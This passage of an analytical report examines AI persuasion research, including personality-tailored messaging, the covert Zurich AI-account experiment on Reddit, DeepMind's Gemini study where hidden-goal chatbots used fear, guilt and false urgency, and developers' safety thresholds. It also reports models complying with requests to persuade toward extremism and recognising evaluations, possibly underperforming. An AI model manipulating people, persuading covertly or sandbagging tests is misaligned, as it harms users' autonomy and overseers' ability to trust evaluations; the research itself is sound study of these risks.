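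The chatbot doesn't know T, so it estimates it and sends the message that fits the estimate. If both are normally distributed and correlate at r, the people it takes for extraverts have an average T of r × √(2/π), or about 0.80r. The people it takes for introverts have an average T of −0.80r. Multiplying by b and m gives the same result for both groups:

average gain = 0.80 × b × r

The gain is proportional to the correlation. Peters, Cerf and Matz found an average correlation of r = 0.443 for a chatbot that probed for personality and r = 0.117 for a plain assistant. If a perfect profile adds 2 points on a 100-point scale, the first chatbot's profile adds 0.89 points and the second's adds 0.23. Two points is a generous assumption, since the personal information in the large British experiments added only 0.43.

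The chatbot would put about 65% of people on the correct side of the median with the better profile and 54% with the worse one. With the better profile, the model gives an average gain of 0.89 points. This is higher than the roughly 0.6 points that would result if 65% of people gained 2 points and the rest lost 2, because most of the people the chatbot misplaces are near the median, where it hardly matters which message they get.

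Correcting for a questionnaire reliability of 0.8 would raise the correlation of 0.443 to about 0.50 and the gain from 0.89 to 0.99.

Matz and colleagues' iPhone advertisements give a rough idea of b in dollars. When people rated several advertisements, they would pay $33 more after seeing the extraverts' version for each additional standard deviation of extraversion. If the effect was equal and opposite for the introverts' version, a perfect profile would add about $26 to the price, the probing chatbot's profile $12 and the plain assistant's $3. But when people saw only one advertisement, matching had almost no effect on the price, so b may be close to zero.

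### When a weak profile is useless

The model assumes that the two messages are equally persuasive on average, which is often false. Suppose b is still about 2.5, but the extraverts' message is 2 points more persuasive on average, perhaps because it contains better evidence. The chatbot should then send the introverts' message only to people whose expected extraversion is at least 0.4 standard deviations below average.

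With r = 0.117, a person's estimate would have to be 3.4 standard deviations below average to justify that, which is true of about one person in 3,000. Everyone else should get the message they would have got without a profile.

The gains also depend on how people respond to a mismatch. A chatbot might pitch its message at an exact level of extraversion instead of choosing between two messages. If the loss grows with the square of the distance between the message and the person, the best guess reduces the average loss by a fraction r², so a modest correlation becomes much less valuable. If only people more than one standard deviation from average respond to tailoring, and they all respond equally strongly, accuracy matters in much the same way as in the simple model.

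This table gives the gain in points over the best untailored message:

| Assumption | r = 0.117 | r = 0.443 | Perfect profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good messages, effect proportional to the trait | 0.23 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Two equally good messages, only people far from average respond | 0.28 | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| One message better by 2 points on average | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.16 |
| Message pitched at an exact level of the trait | 0.03 | 0.39 | 2.00 |

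The third row seems the most realistic for political arguments, because messages that supply facts tend to persuade most people more than the alternatives do. Improving the profile from 0.117 to 0.443 would then produce a larger relative gain than under the simple model, but the absolute gain would still be small.

All four rows treat each message separately. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) tested this assumption with AI-written messages that encouraged people to exercise. It reports no detectable benefit from Big Five tailoring for any single message. But participants who received a larger share of tailored messages rated them as more personalised and appropriate, and reported less negative emotion. Perhaps tailoring works slowly by changing how people see the sender. The second result compares different people, though, and neither result shows that anyone exercised more.

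### When mistakes cost more than correct guesses gain

A message for the wrong kind of person could do more harm than a message for the right kind does good. If a correct guess adds g points to the effect of an untailored message and a wrong guess takes away c, tailoring pays only when

share of correct guesses > c / (g + c)

When g and c are equal, using a profile is worthwhile if the chatbot guesses right more than 50% of the time. If a wrong guess loses three times as much influence as a correct guess gains, the chatbot has to be right more than 75% of the time, which neither of the two profiles above would achieve.

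Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured the effects of both matched and mismatched targeting, using social media posts that asked for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote generic posts and posts for 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw some posts for their own group, some generic ones and some for a group unlike theirs. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man saw a post for young, non-religious, left-wing women.

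In the second of two studies, 642 Americans rated the AI's correctly tailored posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94, and its falsely tailored posts 4.55. The first study, with 658 people, found the same pattern. Correct tailoring therefore didn't make the AI's posts more persuasive, and false tailoring made them clearly less so, which would make every imperfect profile worse than none. False tailoring didn't lower the ratings of posts by human writers, possibly because the AI followed its instructions about the audience more closely than they did.

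The donations in the second study showed nearly the opposite pattern. Participants could give away a 10-cent bonus, and averaged over human and AI writers, each correctly tailored post received 13.7% of it. Generic posts received 11.1% and falsely tailored ones 11.0%, so correct tailoring increased donations and false tailoring barely reduced them. In the first study, correct tailoring did not raise significantly more money than generic posts.

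These conflicting results make it hard to conclude much about how far errors in a profile reduce influence. People compared the posts side by side with pennies at stake, and the false profiles were wrong about nearly everything. A chatbot that mistakes a slightly introverted person for a slightly extraverted one makes a much smaller error, and the person may never notice.

### Choosing whom to approach

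An advertiser can also use a profile to choose whom to approach rather than what to say. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of aiming online casino advertisements at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling.

In the simple model, suppose the advertiser has only one message, with an extra effect of b × T, and sends it only to the tenth of people with the highest estimated T. Their average T is about 1.75r, so the message moves them an extra 1.75 × b × r points on average. That is more than twice the gain from choosing between two messages. With the same b as before, the extra effect is 4.4 points for a perfect profile, 1.9 for r = 0.443 and 0.5 for r = 0.117.

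With r = 0.443, about 29% of the people selected would really belong to the highest tenth, compared with 14% with r = 0.117 and 10% if the advertiser picked people at random. An inaccurate profile can therefore concentrate a harmful campaign on vulnerable people, even if it is nearly useless for tailoring messages to them. A chatbot's operator can't target people as freely, because people choose to open the chatbot, but could still decide which users it steers towards a purchase.

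### Personality targeting on Facebook

The same 2017 paper is the best-known field test of inferred personality. Its three advertising campaigns reached about 3.7 million people on Facebook. Advertisers couldn't target users by personality, but they could target those who had "liked" particular things. The researchers used MyPersonality, the database from which Peters and Matz later took their Facebook posts, to find Likes typical of people with high or low scores on a trait. For instance, "Making People Laugh" was typical of extraverts, and the science-fiction title "Stargate" was typical of introverts. The researchers therefore inferred each person's personality from a single Like.

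| Product | Tailored to | Compared with | Purchases or installs | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Extraversion | Advertisement for the opposite personality | 390 | 1.54 (1.25–1.90) |
| Crossword app | Openness | Advertisement for the opposite personality | 500 | 1.31 (1.09–1.58) |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | Company's standard advertisement | 1,837 | 1.15 (1.05–1.27) |

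The beauty campaign led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached when the advertisement matched their supposed personality, and about 10 when it didn't. A 54% increase is commercially valuable, but very few women bought anything after seeing either version.

The first two campaigns compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones. In the simple model, that difference is twice the gain over picking a message at random. The puzzle campaign compared tailored text with a standard advertisement. Everyone in the tailored group saw the same new text, a question about whether they'd had a hard day and a suggestion to wind down with a puzzle. That text may have been a better advertisement for any audience, although Matz, Kosinski and colleagues report evidence that its general appeal wasn't the whole explanation. The audience's average extraversion was −0.25. If that is in standard deviations,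 roughly 40% of the people targeted as introverts were more extraverted than average.

A more serious problem is that nobody assigned Facebook users to advertisements at random. Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software selects the viewers of each advertisement based on how likely they are to respond. Suppose most of the extraverts who saw the lively beauty advertisement were keen make-up buyers, but few of the introverts who saw it were. The matched advertisement would then sell more even if its wording had no special effect on extraverts. The same person could also see more than one version.

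*Reply to Eckles et al.* (2018) agrees that such software can threaten the validity of field studies but considers it unlikely to explain the researchers' results. It mainly argues that matching had worked in several campaigns with different methods, and that a quirk of delivery would probably not favour the matched advertisement every time. This makes an accidental bias less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a bias caused by the matching itself, as in the make-up example, because that could recur in every campaign.

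The click data are another reason for caution. In the beauty campaign, matched advertisements got no more clicks than mismatched ones (odds ratio 1.00), so the whole difference in purchases arose after people reached the shop's website. The matched advertisements could have put visitors in a better mood to buy, but they could also have reached different visitors.

The researchers encouraged others to repeat the work with Facebook's newer tools for comparing advertisements, but those tools haven't solved the problem. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes research, including a real test on an advertising platform, which found that the platform still showed the competing advertisements to different kinds of people. Advertisers can still use such a test to learn which advertisement will sell more on that platform, but psychologists can't use it to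 learn whether the wording changed anyone's behaviour.

The campaigns therefore give fairly good evidence that targeting by Likes sold more products, and weaker evidence that matching the message to personality was the reason. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues call their estimates conservative because a person's full history would produce a better profile than one Like. That follows from the simple model, but they did not compare profiles of different accuracy, and they left open whether matching works equally well across the range of a trait.

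### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a randomised comparison without telling the people involved. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who changes their mind, even partly, awards the successful commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts.

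According to the extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?*, the system assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another language model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third, a model imitated the forum's style after being trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts of each reply, used a language model to pick the best one in a knockout tournament, and posted it after a researcher checked it.

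The personalised replies received a delta 18.0% of the time, the generic ones 16.8% and the imitations 9.0%. Ordinary human comments received one 2.7% of the time, though the researchers didn't assign those at random.

The advantage of personalisation was 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about equally large, its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +9.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit or a moderate harm. The researchers also discarded more than half of the posts because users later deleted them, leaving 478. If a reply affected whether someone deleted their post, the deletions could have biased the comparison.

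The difference may be small because the guesses about users were wrong, or because they were right but of little use for writing a better argument. The abstract reports no check of their accuracy. The profiles also contained no personality scores, and the generic condition was a strong baseline because people on this forum explain at length why they hold their view.

The forum's moderators called the experiment "unauthorized" when they revealed it in April 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the moderators also disputed the need for the experiment, because OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting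 on people who hadn't consented.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers decided not to publish the results in a journal, and that the university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The public therefore has a short summary of a field experiment whose methods no journal reviewed.

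### Persuading without a profile

A profile adds less when the chatbot can also respond to the reasons people give. If what they say and what the profile contains are independent clues to which message will work, their correlations combine as

combined r = √(r₁² + r₂²)

Suppose the chatbot can predict the better message from the conversation alone with a correlation of 0.5. Adding a profile with r = 0.443 raises this to 0.67, while adding one with r = 0.117 raises it only to 0.51. If a perfect prediction is still worth 2 points, the profiles now add 0.34 and 0.03 points instead of 0.89 and 0.23. A profile that partly repeats what the person has already said may add even less.

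The closest experiments vary whether the persuader has information about the other person, rather than how accurate that information is. In a game from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader tries to get another player to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts about the proposals. The persuader can see what the other player knows and values in half of the conditions, and has to ask or guess in the rest.

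When the other player was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 model won 65% of games with this information and 6% without it. Against people who were playing an assigned role, it won 66% with the information and 51% without it, a difference that was not significant. Against people acting on their own values, it won 94% with the information and 43% without it.

The last result is large, but it comes from only 18 games with the information and 23 without. Moore and colleagues also excluded more than half of the games in that experiment because people's first choices didn't fit their survey answers, and the difference was no longer significant when they relaxed this rule. o3 also received far more useful information than a personality score, since it was given people's views on the outcomes at stake, such as whether AI development should speed up.

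Without that information, o3 asked people with their own values an average of only 0.6 questions per game about what they knew or wanted, but stated about five facts about the proposals. It still persuaded 43% of them. People sometimes volunteer what matters to them, and sometimes a large number of facts is enough to persuade them.

### More data without known accuracy

Little research has addressed the question directly. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly personalised the AI's messages. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) hypothesises that using a broader profile will change opinions more than using only a person's previous answer, but leaves this for others to test.

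A small experiment from Adelaide University illustrates why having more data is different from having a more accurate profile. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements and adapted its tone to them. Participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale in these conversations (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across the whole study, including conversations after the researchers had revealed the sensing, opinions moved an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position (0.06 to 1.07).

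Once participants knew about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but its effect on opinions didn't clearly change. The announcement always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. As with the warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested, knowing about the tailoring doesn't seem to protect people reliably.

Nobody checked whether the chatbot inferred people's emotions correctly. In some conversations, it received the person's heartbeat measurements and instructions to infer their state and choose a suitable tone, while in the others it received neither. With both, it asked fewer questions and made more plain statements. The instructions may have made it more persuasive even if the measurements were useless. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the instructions and giving the chatbot another person's measurements.

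## What do developers' persuasion tests with human participants measure?

Companies that build chatbots run their own persuasion experiments, partly to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published an unusually detailed one, in which Akbulut and colleagues tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They found that a chatbot with a hidden goal can often change people's decisions more than written arguments do. The study provides much less evidence about manipulation, which was its subject. It provides no evidence about personality, because the researchers neither gave Gemini a profile of the participants nor checked what it inferred about them.

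### Hidden goals and one-sided cards

The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Every participant went through the same steps:

1. They gave an opinion from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy, how they would split $1,000 between a safer fund and a riskier one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.
2. They talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges, or turned over a set of cards.
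3. They gave their opinion again.
4. They had the chance to act on it, sometimes at the cost of part of their pay.
5. They learned which parts of the study were invented.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the manipulation group, Gemini had secret instructions to win the person over to one side using particular manipulative tactics. In the goal-only group, it had the same kind of secret goal but no instruction to use those tactics, and it was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group read the cards.

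The cards were also one-sided. In the finance studies, three cards praised the fund that the participant was meant to end up favouring, and three criticised the other fund. The cards can persuade people too, so they are a more demanding control condition than no message.

The actions participants could take differed by topic. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3 (£3 in Britain, ₹180 in India) to a campaigning non-profit. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a professional adviser and stake a small extra bonus on the investments they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement.

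### Turning opinions into odds ratios

The large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how many points people moved on average. Akbulut and colleagues instead counted how many people passed a threshold that depended on where each person started.

People who already leaned towards the assigned side, or who started at exactly 50, counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. If the assigned side was at the top, someone with a starting score of s had to reach

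s + (100 − s)/2

so a person who started at 60 had to reach 80, and a person who started at 90 had to reach 95. People who started on the opposite side counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint.

A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a success for the chatbot in the policy studies, while moves from 10 to 45 or from 60 to 79 count as failures. Someone who moved away from the position Gemini argued for counts the same as someone who didn't move at all. A chatbot that convinces some people and repels others would look better on this measure than on the average change in score, and nobody can convert the counts back into points of uplift.

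The researchers then compared each Gemini group with the card group:

odds ratio = (yes ÷ no with Gemini) ÷ (yes ÷ no with cards)

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. In the finance studies, 316 people in the manipulation group strengthened their belief and 328 didn't. With the cards, 99 did and 489 didn't. So the odds ratio is

(316/328) ÷ (99/489) ≈ 0.963 ÷ 0.202 ≈ 4.76

With Gemini, the share of people whose beliefs strengthened rose from 17% to 49%, which is about three times as many people, not nearly five times.

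### Finance, policy and health

The table shows the share of each group that passed the threshold or took the action, calculated from the published counts. The odds ratio relative to the cards is in brackets, and is bold if its 95% interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Manipulation group | Goal-only group | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% (**1.46**) | 55% (**1.39**) | 47% |
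| Policy: flipped belief | 49% (**2.10**) | 46% (**1.83**) | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% (**1.34**) | 39% (**1.25**) | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% (**4.76**) | 42% (**3.53**) | 17% |
| Finance: flipped belief | 65% (**3.44**) | 62% (**3.05**) | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% (1.20) | 19% (1.16) | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% (**1.52**) | 60% (**1.38**) | 52% |
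| Health: strengthened belief | 59% (1.04) | 50% (**0.73**) | 58% |
| Health: flipped belief | 55% (**1.42**) | 41% (0.79) | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% (1.07) | 21% (1.05) | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% (1.16) | 10% (1.02) | 10% |

Gemini changed opinions on policy and finance more than the cards did, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate participants. Its effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent.

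Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. For strengthened beliefs, that ranking depends entirely on the comparison with the cards. In the manipulation group, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 49% of people in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health, which is the reverse order. Finance has by far the highest odds ratio because its cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of people. For flipped beliefs, finance ranks first even without comparing Gemini to the cards.

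The researchers acknowledge that the cards may have affected the ranking. They presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group and the finance cards as analysts' opinions. A customer's report of falling asleep within 15 minutes may be more convincing than an analyst's praise for a fund's track record. They also suggest that talking with Gemini helped people understand the technical details of the investments. If so, part of the large effect in finance came from learning rather than manipulation.

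The card group in finance was also smaller than the others, with 1,020 people against 1,144 and 1,145. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each group, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments, so more people may have dropped out of the card group. But dropout can't explain the main result, because even if all the missing people had passed the threshold, the cards would have strengthened the beliefs of about 26% of people, far below 49%.

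In the health studies, the goal-only version of Gemini strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (50% against 58%). The difference was barely significant after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.041). Participants rated this version's knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and most thought it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

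This result is a useful warning against treating conversation as automatically more persuasive than text. A dull chatbot can lose to six good reviews.

### Differences between India and the other countries

People in India differed from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. In the health and policy studies, people in India were more likely to act, for instance by donating or asking for an adviser, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues that opinion change is a poor guide to behaviour.

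In their tests, Akbulut and colleagues combined all three groups in each country, including the people who only read cards. The tests therefore show that Indians answered and acted differently, but not that they responded differently to Gemini. The researchers still take the results as a sign that AI manipulation may work differently from country to country.

Suppose 50% of Indians sign a petition after talking with Gemini and 45% after reading the cards, compared with 30% and 25% of Britons. Indians' signing rates are 20 points higher, but Gemini adds 5 points in both countries. To find out whether Gemini's effect differs between the countries, the researchers would have to compare the odds ratios from each.

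The materials differed as well. Indian participants considered Indian policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with direct payments, and chose between Indian funds with different returns. Giving people familiar choices is sensible, but it means that a difference in results between countries could come from either the country or the choices. The recommendation to test a model wherever people will use it is still good, because results from British volunteers may not apply to Indians.

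### More manipulative tactics, similar results

The odds ratios measure Gemini's efficacy. To measure its propensity to manipulate, the researchers had a language model search its replies for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against another group
- making them doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making them doubt their own perception
- false promises
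- pressure to conform
- false urgency

The language model did well on clear examples and much less well on borderline ones, so the counts are approximate.

In the policy studies, Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies in the manipulation group and 8.8% in the goal-only group. If those replies were spread randomly across conversations, about 84% of five-reply conversations in the manipulation group and 37% in the goal-only group would contain at least one tactic. The real figures are probably lower because tactics tend to cluster in the same conversations.

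Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy. In the manipulation group, beliefs strengthened 1 percentage point more often (95% interval roughly −4 to +6) and flipped nearly 4 points more often (−2 to +10). These intervals are consistent with a moderate benefit from manipulation, but they make it unlikely that the extra tactics produced most of Gemini's effect.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier comparison that supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective.

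In the health studies, however, the manipulation group had more flips than the goal-only group, 55% against 41%. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy studies, where they had checked the language model's accuracy, so they don't know what Gemini did differently in the health studies. It may have frightened people about side effects, or its instructions may just have made it less repetitive. Participants in the manipulation group did rate it as more knowledgeable and enjoyable.

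The researchers also checked which tactics were associated with which outcomes. Beliefs changed less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, because Gemini may have used it mainly when people were already resisting. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigns the tactics.

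Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to undermine someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, just as a shopkeeper who lies to a customer has done wrong even if the customer buys nothing. A developer who accepts this has a reason to reduce manipulative tactics even if those tactics don't make the chatbot more persuasive.

### What the comparisons can support

The odds ratios in the table compare a conversation with a set of cards, though they are often read as measures of manipulation. A conversation is longer, can contain many more facts and lets the chatbot respond to objections. Akbulut and colleagues call the outcome "persuasive efficacy" because they can't tell whether a person gave way to a manipulative tactic or to a good argument.

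Comparing the two Gemini groups comes closer to isolating manipulation, but even the goal-only version doesn't fully meet the researchers' definition of rational persuasion. That definition requires transparent goals, and this version concealed its goal from everyone who talked to it.

Neither group used Gemini as Google ships it. Someone who asks about a sleeping tablet isn't normally talking to a chatbot that has been secretly told to promote one brand. None of the human participants talked with a version that had no side to argue for. In dialogues with simulated users, such a version used manipulative tactics in only 1.9% of replies. The experiment therefore shows what somebody could do with Gemini by giving it a hidden goal, but provides little evidence about its everyday effect on users.

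The behavioural outcomes have a further problem, because the researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion. They counted a signature as a success if the petition also matched Gemini's side, so Gemini could raise the number of successes just by changing opinions, without making anyone more willing to sign.

A rough calculation suggests that this mattered. If nobody who started on the assigned side left it, about 69% of the card group and 77% of the manipulation group ended up there. If those people had signed at the same rate in both groups, signing would have risen from 33.6% to about 37.7%. It rose to 40.3%, so changed opinions could account for about 4 of the 7 points. The measure is still relevant to a campaigner, who would have no use for a signature for the other side, but it doesn't independently confirm that the new opinions were strong enough to act on.

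In finance, people staked their bonus on investments they had chosen themselves. As the paper describes it, this measure would also count someone who rejected Gemini's advice and bet on the other fund. The rise from 52% to 62% may have happened partly because people felt more confident after a conversation. Asking for a professional adviser is an even weaker sign of harm, because a careful investor would do that after hearing a sales pitch.

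The funds, supplements and non-profits were all fictitious, partly for ethical reasons. The EU's ban on manipulative AI concerns significant harm, which no responsible experimenter would inflict on volunteers. Inventing them also ensured that nobody already owned the funds or used the supplements. But people know less about an invented supplement than about one that a relative takes, and they probably change their minds about it more easily. Participants in the policy studies also couldn't leave the browser window, whereas in ordinary life some of them would have searched for the non-profit and found nothing about it.

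"Harmful" is also too strong a word for what the study measured. The researchers chose at random which side Gemini would argue for, so moving someone from a volatile technology fund to a diversified one counted as a success, as did the reverse. The study measures whether Gemini can move people toward an option someone else chose, and whether that hurts them depends on who chose it.

In her announcement of the study, King calls the method an "empirically validated toolkit" for measuring manipulation in the real world. The researchers validated parts of it, such as the counting of tactics, and published the materials so that others can repeat the work. But they didn't compare the scores with any manipulation outside the experiment, so the toolkit still lacks evidence of what psychologists call criterion validity.

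Gemini could adapt to what people wrote in both of its groups, so comparing those groups can't reveal the effect of tailoring to personality. Comparing Gemini with the cards can't isolate that effect either, because the cards differ from a conversation in too many other ways. A chatbot that read personalities well could therefore produce the same odds ratios as one that ignored them. Akbulut and colleagues list highly personalised manipulation as a subject for future research.

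### How the results feed a safety threshold

Google DeepMind runs these experiments partly because of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for handling severe risks from new models. The company added harmful manipulation to the framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework defines "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

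In the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for manipulation if three things are true:

- It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour.
- It can do so in particular high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people.
- The result would reasonably be additional expected harm "at severe scale".

"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, which is why the experiments use cards as the control condition. The framework is about misuse, so testing a version with a hidden goal also makes sense. The design is better suited to studying misuse than to studying how Gemini affects ordinary users.

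The company first runs early-warning tests. If the results pass an alert threshold, experts examine the model more closely. The company sets this threshold low enough to give notice before a model reaches the critical level. A model that has reached the critical level needs safeguards, and a written argument that they are adequate, before the public can use it. A model that hasn't reached any of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk.

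For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind based the decision mainly on efficacy. It tested 610 people in Britain: 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did significantly better than the cards on most measures but didn't differ significantly from each other. The company reported that the results were far below the alert threshold and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

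That conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because the written results don't include the alert threshold or an explanation of how an odds ratio translates into severe harm. An odds ratio of 2 for flipped beliefs could be trivial if the flips last an afternoon, or alarming if someone could reproduce them across an electorate. Judging the harm requires estimates of how many people a misuser could reach, how long the effect would last and what those people would then do. The framework acknowledges this weakness, describing the manipulation level as exploratory and research on it as being at an early stage.

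The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro could miss a substantial difference in persuasiveness. If the 421 people were divided evenly, about 210 talked with each model. Roughly half of those would have started on the opposite side, leaving about 105 per model for measuring flips. The experiment then had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one model flipped about 19 percentage points more people than the other. A company that relied on such comparisons could release a series of models, each somewhat more persuasive than the last, without ever finding a statistically significant increase. The comparison with the cards protects against this, provided the cards stay the same.

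### What other developers test

Other companies measure different things under similar names. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* in April 2024. The study tested written arguments, so it belongs with the experiments on advertisements and political messages rather than those on conversation.

OpenAI used to rate its models on persuasion as part of its safety framework. According to ConductAtlas' *Persuasion and Influence Operations Risk*, it rated GPT-4o "medium", which meant that the risk was worth disclosing but not serious enough to block the release. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but not on persuasion. (A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests.) OpenAI may still test persuasion in other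 ways, but a high score would not by itself put a model in one of these three categories.

xAI has gone the other way. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities to assess, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but its test measures something rather different from Google DeepMind's. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test that Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview, describes a simulated social network where the model must run a whole campaign by itself. In one scenario, it tries to discourage people from voting by faking a grassroots movement. Moderators and opponents obstruct it. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, with less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what the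 model can do.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version scored within the range associated with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic also says that the test relies on simulation and appears to be saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

A Claude model scored in the range of its developer's threshold for manipulation, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed well below its own. These results don't show that Claude is more manipulative than Gemini, because the two tests measure different abilities. Claude's test concerned running a campaign, which takes planning, managing many accounts and avoiding moderators. A model could be excellent at all three even if its posts changed nobody's mind. Google DeepMind's experiment measures whether one conversation changes one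 person, but not whether a model could find large numbers of people to talk to.

Some tests measure only whether a model cooperates. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced longer test conversations about election integrity, in which the model gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, outside researchers Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people to do harmful things, such as join extremist movements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without any trick to get around its safeguards.

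That result seems to conflict with the testing that Google DeepMind commissioned for the same model. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. Both findings could be accurate, because the two tests used different prompts and different definitions of a bad response. A persuasive speech written on request may have a harmful purpose but contain nothing that a classifier would flag as overtly harmful.

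A model's willingness to persuade also matters for the threshold. A misuser has to get past the refusals of a persuasive model that won't argue for atrocities, but if the model complies with nearly every request, its efficacy with a hidden goal is close to what the misuser would get.

Newer models are harder to test because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the new model is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier ones, and that it is unclear how much this affects the results. OpenAI cautions in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model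 is reliable in other settings.

The same problem could arise in persuasion experiments, though these remarks aren't about them. A model that recognises a test could use fewer manipulative tactics than usual, which would lower its measured propensity, or argue less well than it can, which would lower its measured efficacy. Real participants probably give it fewer clues than a simulated social network does, but secret instructions to promote an invented supplement are still a fairly good clue that it is being tested.

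## Can simulated people and model judges replace human participants?

Experiments with human participants are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical. Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people to test one model. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Thousand Faces*, generated 58,023 persuasive dialogues for a single comparison without recruiting anyone. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, point to the ethical problem. No responsible researcher would test whether a chatbot can talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group.

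Developers therefore use three kinds of substitute for human participants. Each relies on a different assumption to predict how much real people would change.

| Substitute | What it measures | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated persuadee | Whether a language model playing a person changes its answer | The model gives way to the arguments that people give way to, and resists the ones they resist |
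| Model judge | How persuasive or how good a text looks to a language model | Texts with higher scores change people more |
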